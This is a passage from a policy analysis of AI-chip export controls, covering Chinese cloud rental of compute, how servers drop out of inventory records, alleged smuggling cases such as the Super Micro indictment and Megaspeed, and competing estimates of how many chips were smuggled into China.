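A customer can hide behind a shell company when it opens a cloud account, much as a smuggler can when buying a server. It can also divide its work among several providers. For example, a restricted company that wanted 3,000 H100s could rent 600 from each of five unconnected data centres. Each would supply about 9.5 million TPP, below the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million.

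Heim and Egan suggest that providers ask who ultimately owns each customer. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that could let two cloud companies find out whether they share a large customer without showing each other the rest of their lists. This would catch a company that used the same name with both providers, but not one that used a different shell company with each, unless the providers had also traced the real owner.

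Closing an account prevents further use, but a customer that has finished training a model can keep the model and run it elsewhere. To stop this, the cloud company would have to act during training, when it is earning the most from the customer.

A provider might also be reluctant to cut off a customer. In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers have reserved much of the available computing power on contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025, the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, that is 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold in the new rule. A provider that built a data centre for one such customer would risk its own survival by cutting that customer off.

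These deals were legal when the companies made them. BIS could have restricted them by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but historically it did not. The Carnegie Endowment thinks BIS probably judged that remote access was not yet an imminent threat. Carnegie also suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, a policy that persuaded them to rent from data centres in the United States would help the government see what they were doing.

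### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent, and each cloud company knows only how much it rents to them. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

ChinaTalk therefore made its own estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds the values up and repeats this many times. The inputs included large clusters abroad that Chinese companies use, above all one in Johor linked to ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. The simulation also used ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered capacity. The median result was about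 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

That would be more than a third of the computing power available to China, which ChinaTalk put at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and more than twice the article's estimate for smuggled chips, 452,000. If these figures are even roughly right, a government that tracked down every smuggled chip would still miss the larger source.

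The estimate is uncertain because the multiplier for undiscovered capacity has to be a guess, and some of the other inputs came from tender documents, which show only what an organisation planned to rent. Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* reports that Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, said it had not gone ahead with one such purchase. A second ChinaTalk writer, working from what Chinese AI models would need, independently reached nearly the same total of 2.8 million. But that check covers all of China's computing power, so the rented part could be wrong even if the total is right.

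ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. But that delay matters little, because during training the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

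King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, finds that the public evidence is consistent with Chinese companies renting anywhere from about 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total from known deals. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and capacity set aside for the leading American AI developers. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one, provided that the press reports behind it are accurate.

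The Commerce Department could get better figures without anyone inspecting a data centre. Heim and Egan proposed that American cloud companies tell it every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region, which the companies already know. But a report by region could count a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore as a Singaporean customer, so the companies would have to report where each customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

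## How hardware drops out of the record

The four views rest partly on different ideas of why chips go missing. If a few dishonest customers cause most of the losses, suppliers can do a lot by screening buyers more carefully, as they are already expected to do under the knowledge standard. But if chips tend to drop out of the record when they change hands, even between honest companies, someone will also have to check the hardware after it arrives.

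"Missing" covers several quite different events. The first five in this table can happen to honest companies, while the last three are deliberate.

| What happens | What the old record still shows | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff move a server without updating the inventory | The server at its previous site | A count at both sites |
| A repairer replaces a faulty module | The old module's serial number | The return form, with both numbers |
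| A recycler resells hardware it should have destroyed | The hardware destroyed | Proof of destruction for each serial number |
| The owner goes out of business | A holder that no longer exists | The liquidator's list of assets and buyers |
| A thief takes a shipment on the road | The shipment on its way to the buyer | The buyer's receiving report |
| A buyer names a false end user | A company that never meant to use the chip | Evidence that the named company is running it |
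| A holder sells the chip without telling anyone | The seller as holder | The new holder's invoice |
| A holder sends the chip to a prohibited place after delivery | The chip at its approved site | A second count |

### Losses without a smuggler

Morgan Stanley lost thousands of devices through careless disposal. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that the bank's brokerage arm, Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, would pay $35 million for failing to protect customers' personal data. According to the SEC, the firm had hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to decommission old hard drives and servers. The movers sold thousands of devices to a third party, and these eventually turned up on an internet auction site, some still holding customers' data. Morgan Stanley, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, never recovered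 most of the devices.

Morgan Stanley's record of the devices ended when the movers took them away. The firm could have discovered the loss by comparing the serial numbers of everything it sent away with proof of destruction for each device. It did find a smaller loss through a similar comparison, when it reconciled its records while replacing servers in its branch offices and found that 42 servers were missing.

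When a company closes, the people who tracked its hardware usually leave before the hardware does. The Canadian computer retailer NCIX went bankrupt in December 2017. The following year a security consultant, Travis Doering, reported finding its servers for sale on Craigslist with customer records still on them. The seller told him they came from a landlord to whom NCIX owed rent. A liquidator with a complete list of the servers could have noticed that some were still in a rented building.

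Theft in transit is usually noticed sooner, because somebody is waiting for the goods. In October 2021 thieves took a shipment of graphics cards from a truck carrying them from San Francisco to a distribution centre in Southern California. The manufacturer, EVGA, announced that it would not register the stolen cards or honour their warranties, but it had no way of finding cards that never came back to it.

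A manufacturer can also lose track of a chip when an independent company repairs it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's restricted AI chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. An honest owner may also use an independent repairer once the warranty has run out. In either case, the manufacturer will not hear about a replaced module.

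The Morgan Stanley, NCIX and EVGA cases did not involve data-centre AI chips, so they are only a rough guide. A bank may treat a ten-year-old server as rubbish, but no sensible company would do that with a new $250,000 one. The cases will become a better guide as today's chips age and their owners start paying people to take them away.

### Operation Gatekeeper

People who deliberately take hardware off the record often start by naming the wrong user in the paperwork. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a Chinese national and two U.S. citizens conspired from about May 2023 to obtain servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. They allegedly named Thai companies as the purchasers.

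In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over the previous year, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

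The $160 million includes failed attempts to get hardware to China. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 1,776 H100s as having reached China. At about $31,000 each, they would have been worth some $55 million, which means much of the $160 million in hardware may never have arrived.

A BIS special agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) shows where the record stopped. A Houston company, apparently Hao Global, bought at least $60 million of GPUs from a large American technology company. On 14 March 2025 it scheduled a consignment for pickup at the seller's distribution centre. The chips reached a logistics firm's warehouse in New York the next day. That firm was handling freight for a logistics company based in China, and its orders typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions.

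The record of the GPUs ended inside the United States, when the seller handed them to the warehouse. The seller knew it had sold GPUs, but the warehouse had only an order for pallets of a certain size. In the wider scheme that Fox describes, the export filings listed the goods as adapters or controllers, so an official who searched the filings for GPUs would not have found them.

Before releasing the next consignment, the seller could have asked the Houston company where it had installed its earlier purchases. But the sale was between two American companies, so it needed no export licence unless the seller knew the chips were going abroad. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not have covered it either.

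After a tip in May 2025, agents visited a New Jersey warehouse and found some of the hardware. They saw people replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a company that investigators believe to be fake, and BIS then detained the chips. Fox wrote the affidavit to support charges against another man, Benlin Yuan, and prosecutors separately charged a third, Fanyue Gong. The claims about straw purchasers, who buy goods for a hidden customer, come from these two cases and were still allegations when the department announced the charges in December 2025.

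### The Super Micro indictment

Prosecutors allege a much larger scheme in an indictment unsealed in March 2026. The three defendants are presumed innocent.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, two of the three defendants worked for an American server manufacturer. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and head of business development, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro confirmed that prosecutors had told it about the indictment. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the company is not a defendant and says it cooperated. Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to The Next Web's *The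 dummy server and the chip war*.

The alleged chain had four steps:

1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers for customers in China, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro, which assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
3. Company-1 had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes.
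4. The boxes went to buyers in China, without a licence from BIS.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Some news reports, including the one by Singh and colleagues, give this as the amount smuggled, but the U.S. Department of Justice gives a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China. According to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought, and "most" of the servers went to China. If that is right, servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion went there.

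The parties' records would have looked quite normal:

| Party | What its records would have shown | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's compliance team | Orders from Company-1, papers naming it as the end user and an audit in August 2025 | The defendants and Company-1's executives falsified the papers, and non-working replicas stood in for servers at the audit |
| Company-1 | Purchases from Super Micro, stored in rented warehouses | The real servers had already gone to China |
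| Logistics company | A shipment of unmarked boxes | The boxes held restricted servers |
| BIS | An inspection of Company-1's purchases | The defendants used some of the same replicas to try to pass it |

The delivery to Company-1 was the last accurate entry in the record, which broke off when Company-1 handed the servers to the logistics company. The servers' purpose had been misstated in the paperwork since the first order.

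An audit should have caught this, since replicas cannot run software. But according to the indictment, as reported by KEYT, one of the auditors was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and received photographs and videos instead. More simply, Super Micro could have asked for the buyer's lease and power contract before shipping the next order, since a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers needs buildings and electricity to run them.

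If the allegations are true, the customer was dishonest, but better screening by the seller would not necessarily have helped. Two of the people accused of deceiving Super Micro's compliance team were senior colleagues. The compliance staff needed information that neither the customer nor their own sales executives had supplied. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to Company-1, and Epoch AI dates that hold to long before the indictment became public.

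### The gap at Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is harder to judge, because the public evidence of missing chips is a difference between two counts. Megaspeed, founded by Alice Huang, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces the company to 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road set up a unit in Singapore. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times.

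Bloomberg had earlier reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Thairath Online explains that this figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed's servers at its various sites and found the equivalent of some 86,000 GPUs, in a passage of the Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quotes. The difference is

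136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

The 50,000 chips were not necessarily all smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. Crypto News Navigator reports that a spokesperson described Megaspeed's services as permitted cloud activity. That may be true, but it explains who was using the chips, not where the other 50,000 were.

The two counts might also differ for ordinary reasons. If Nvidia made its catalogue before the last imports arrived, those chips would appear only in the customs data. A server that went to Malaysia first and then to Indonesia could count as an import twice. Some chips may have been in a warehouse, waiting for a building or a power connection. Megaspeed may also have sold some to local companies, and such sales often needed no licence at the time. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI's model allows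 for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China.

On the other hand, 50,000 is a lot of chips to have in storage. They would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which seem to make up most of the gap, draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so together the servers could draw nearly 90 megawatts. If they were running somewhere in Malaysia or Indonesia, an electricity company would be billing someone for that much power.

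The US government was suspicious of Megaspeed well before it acted in public. MeriTalk and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) give these dates:

- 2024: the Commerce Department opened an investigation.
- May 2025: its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
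- 17 November 2026: the Commerce and Justice Departments published an account of the investigation.
- 23 November 2026: the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List.

The May 2025 request covered "direct or indirect sales", according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Indirect sales matter because hardware could still reach Megaspeed through other suppliers after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. If those records are accurate, some Nvidia hardware was still reaching the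 group after June 2025.

Neither the investigation nor the blacklisting proves that Megaspeed broke the law. The agencies' statement announced no charges (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation (The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). One of the six other blacklisted companies is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake and denied ever diverting chips (Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*).

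The listing, under which BIS will now by default refuse licences to supply the seven companies, also has limits. Chris McGuire, the former US official, argued that it would have little effect on purchases of chips made in Taiwan because BIS had left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because BIS's foreign direct product rule already covers the most advanced of those chips. Both arguments are about what Megaspeed can buy next. The listing does not change where its chips from before November 2025 are.

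Customs records of the chips that arrived in the country don't match Nvidia's record of the chips it found in the data centre racks. The most useful check would be to take the serial numbers from the suppliers' invoices and ask Megaspeed to show, on a single date, that each chip was in a rack, in a storeroom or covered by a sales contract. Until someone publishes that comparison, 50,000 is best read as the number of chips that still need to be accounted for.

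### A rack in Shanghai

Investigators and journalists usually start with a sale and try to find out where the hardware went. In November 2026 Bloomberg did the reverse, tracing a machine in China back to its original buyer.

A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72 as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. The lender's filings included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made the rack.

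Gigabyte first declined to name the buyer. Three days after the report appeared, it said it had traced the serial number to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, but did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had shipped the rack legally as a sample unit, with the necessary permits and a signed promise from the customer not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte then made further, smaller deliveries to the same customer.

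There was a good record of the rack in Taiwan and another in Shanghai, but no public record of what happened in between. The gap began when the rack left the Malaysian customer, or perhaps a later holder, and nobody has shown who moved it. Shanghai Shuoyao describes itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

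A company that receives a sample is supposed to test it, so Gigabyte could have asked for the results, or for a remote connection to the working rack, before sending anything more. It seems to have relied on the written promise instead. Such a promise gives the supplier grounds to stop deliveries once it learns of a breach, but Gigabyte started looking only after reporters gave it the serial number.

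The trace also depended on luck. Another company at the same site told its lender about 32 servers with H200 chips but left out the serial numbers, and Bloomberg found those servers much harder to trace. Customs descriptions can reveal even less. In May 2025 the same company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, described in the documents as "storage chassis" at $264,108 each. The Straits Times notes that this price is far too high for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's older Hopper chips. An official who compared the description with the price might have inspected the shipment, but its contents remain unconfirmed.

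The Malaysian government was poorly placed to help. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports of chips, and that its trade minister has asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers. In the Gigabyte case, Nvidia might have had to ask Gigabyte who the buyer was.

### Servers for sale in Malaysia

Some sellers advertise restricted hardware openly. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes research into one of them, Foshan Runli Technology, by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records. In September 2026 Runli offered Russian customers a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips that it said was in Malaysia. In October it offered 80 such servers, or 640 chips, for delivery through Hong Kong. They would have cost roughly $80 million at the Chinese grey-market price of about $1 million per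 server.

An advertisement is weak evidence that the goods exist. A dealer may advertise stock that belongs to someone else, or that it hopes to find once a customer has paid. WireScreen found trade records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russia, but the records did not show who made the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips.

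If the 80 servers exist, their last proper record is probably an invoice to a lawful buyer that either resold them or lent its name to the purchase. With the serial number of one server, the manufacturer could look up the original customer. The route to Russia had needed an American licence all along, but on the day the November 2026 rule took effect, Runli told its followers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal re-export.

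### A few large buyers or many small sales?

The known cases suggest that a few customers account for most diverted chips. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, Company-1 and Megaspeed, which appear to be different companies, account for about 130,000 of roughly 157,000 chips, or more than four-fifths. The number of known networks is also small. The Commerce and Justice Departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

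But large schemes are easier to find. In what looks like the Malaysian case that CNAS described, the $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, according to the report that Epoch AI quotes. A buyer of two servers would not have had a visit. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The total is less than 3 per cent of what prosecutors say left Company-1 in a few weeks.

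The buyers in China can be small as well. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of larger contracts. Epoch AI cites newspaper investigations that found dozens of dealers, one of whom said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Some of these chips may have come from the large schemes, so adding the two groups together could count the same chips twice.

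Establishing what was in a shipment can also take a formal investigation. Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that Singapore was trying to find out whether Dell and Super Micro servers sent to Malaysia contained chips that the United States bars from China. Avellar and Grunewald say that tracking chips that pass through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

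Dishonest customers probably cause most of the diversion and get away with it because handovers are weak. In each of the large cases, a supplier or official had a document recording a delivery and relied on the recipient, or someone working with the recipient, for everything after that. Honest companies also lose hardware at this point, though the evidence so far suggests they lose much less.

Nvidia seems to be focusing on its customers. It cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half in 2026, according to a Financial Times report that TechRadar relays. This should make another Company-1 less likely, at least among companies Nvidia approves directly. But the buyers it removed may still have their chips, and Nvidia has less influence over them than when they hoped to buy more.

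## How many chips are unaccounted for

Nobody has counted the AI chips that are unaccounted for. The published estimates cover only restricted chips smuggled into China. Each count would include chips that the other leaves out. A server stolen in Warsaw that never went to China is missing but not in the smuggling estimates, while a smuggled server may still be recorded at its approved site, so nobody is looking for it. But supporters of new duties rely mainly on the smuggling estimates, so it matters how reliable those estimates are.

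The most detailed estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI began with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged diversion or reported missing chips. It left out attempts known to have failed.

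| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1, in the Super Micro indictment | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 28,000 | about 28,000 |
| Epoch AI's total, from unrounded figures | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases because no court has ruled on them. It assumes that between half and all of Company-1's servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It then lowers the estimate for the whole list by roughly another 20 per cent to allow for inaccurate reporting.

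Using the midpoint of each range gives a rough idea of what is left:

(106,000 + 55,500 + 28,000) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100-equivalents

### How much do investigators miss?

The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has found. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 per cent of it, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent.)

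No one has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI based its figure partly on tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, at 33 per cent. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose that person's earlier shipments. That is reasonable, since server purchases leave invoices. But no one has audited chips at random, which is how tax authorities can find out what they miss.

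The detection rate has a huge effect on the answer. In its simplest form, the calculation is

total smuggled = amount found ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 found) | Total after the rough discounts (150,000 found) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 600,000 |
| 50% | 564,000 | 300,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's actual model is a Monte Carlo simulation, like ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power, and it varies the detection rate, the accuracy of the reporting and the uncertain cases. The median from this half of the model was about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The right-hand column comes fairly close to that median, but it uses a typical value for every input, which does not generally give the median of all the runs.

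Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that large and small schemes are equally easy to find, which is doubtful. Suppose investigators have found 80 per cent of the smuggling by large networks such as Company-1 but only 10 per cent of that by small ones. The discounted figures would then imply about 160,000 H100-equivalents from large networks and 225,000 from small ones, for a total of 385,000. Most of the undetected chips would have gone through small dealers, and a supplier that vetted only its biggest customers would miss them.

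### Counting dealers in China

Epoch AI based a second estimate on dealers in China. Selling US-restricted chips is not illegal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can call them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later.

The model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It allows for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months in 2025 when the United States had banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, the model raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per dealer, because the Financial Times had found one dealer with nearly $400 million in sales. Epoch AI then scales up the result because it assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers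 and the rest go straight to their users.

For example, if 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000, and the whole trade would come to about 183,000. If each sold 500, the whole trade would be only 46,000. Both sales figures are well within Epoch AI's range for a dealer.

This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulation runs, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities.

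The weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 came out at 660,000, closer to the higher figure even though the lower one has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. For example, averaging a run of 500,000 with one of 2 million gives 1.25 million, and no low value can pull an average down by as much.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. That is justified if they go wrong for different reasons, but both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations, and five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale cases. So the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the published interval.

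### A small share of the world's chips, a large share of China's

The 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but about a third of China's. Epoch AI estimates that China bought legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times the total of the known cases. Smuggled chips would therefore make up nearly a fifth of the Chinese total at the low estimate of 290,000, and more than half at the high estimate.

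A 3 per cent gap is too small to find by comparing global totals. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the organisation found in April that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category of "other" owners. The error had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, more than its median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China.

The percentage is also out of date. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity chipmakers add to the world's stock doubles about every nine months. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 are therefore a shrinking share of the total, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for those smuggled in 2026.

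### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covers only 2024 and gives a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large numbers of servers directly from the manufacturers and send some of them on to China. CNAS stresses that the result is extrapolated from known cases and is not a count of confirmed ones.

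CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers can easily advertise the same server, so the total may count some chips twice.

ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024, treated each chip as one H100-equivalent and added its own estimate for 2025:

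140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000 H100-equivalents

The interval for the total runs from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment became public, and that single case raised it by 30 per cent.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | about 140,000 | uses CNAS's figure | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
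| H100-equivalents, both years | not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because Epoch counts more chips and partly because it assumes faster ones. It assumes that Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and much faster generation, made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, because the Financial Times found they were the most popular model on the black market and the known diversion cases include many of them.

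The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error would affect all three.

### What the documents record

C4ADS counted only transactions it could find in documents. It found 50 shipments, each worth about as much as one eight-chip server, and 56 chips that universities and research institutes bought, for a total of perhaps 450 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 is a thousand times as large.

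The difference comes mostly from the method. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) drew its count of 56 chips from Chinese procurement contracts covering six and a half months. One contract was for four A100s, which a state-owned institute bought for a communications management platform. Records like these would not include a private company's purchase of 2,000 chips from a dealer, or identify the chips in a university's purchase if the contract said only "server". C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

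The shipping records also have problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company accounted for $8.7 million of the $13.4 million total in a single day in March 2025. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a company could have an innocent reason for sending a chip there.

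*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses a larger set of Chinese documents, more than 3,800 military and government procurement records, to trace a network of 374 companies. These findings are good evidence that the trade is widespread, but the number of records doesn't establish how many chips were involved.

Documents like these show that some chips reached China, which a simulation cannot do. But they are unreliable for estimating the total, because smugglers try to keep chips out of such records.

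### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on dealers or court cases. When one country exports goods to another, both record the trade, and the two figures should roughly match. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz compared them for servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the result:

$3.8 billion (China's recorded imports) − $0.6 billion (Malaysia's recorded exports) = $3.2 billion

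Epoch AI describes this pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. That wording is suitably cautious, because a mismatch can also have innocent causes:

- **Indirect sales.** China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
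- **Transit.** A country may leave goods that only pass through a free-trade zone out of its export figures, while the country that receives them still attributes them to it.
- **Classification.** Malaysia might record a machine as computer parts and China might record it as a complete server.
- **Valuation.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not.
- **Timing.** Goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

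Freight and timing could explain only a small part of a sixfold gap. Indirect sales could explain much more. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles racks there. Many servers contain no restricted chips and can go to China legally. According to World Trade Atlas, customs codes cannot separate AI processors from ordinary chips and PCs, so they don't show which shipments contain restricted chips.

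Smuggling would produce a gap in the same direction, because a smuggler has a strong reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese customs. Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong could help tell the two explanations apart. If lawful indirect sales caused the gap, those exports should be large enough to cover the missing $3.2 billion.

Malaysian officials have caught people hiding servers in this way. In October 2026 they seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The paperwork listed them as electric components. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the seizures linked to the same network at just over $25 million, across at least five cases.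 These seizures confirm that the method is used, but they amount to less than 1 per cent of the customs gap and don't show how widely it is used.

If the whole $3.2 billion consisted of AI servers like those in the Company-1 case, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to Epoch AI's 660,000 would count many chips twice.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has disputed nearly all of this. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Business Times. He cited the size of Nvidia's largest systems and the risk that smugglers would lose access to its repairs and spare parts as reasons to doubt it.

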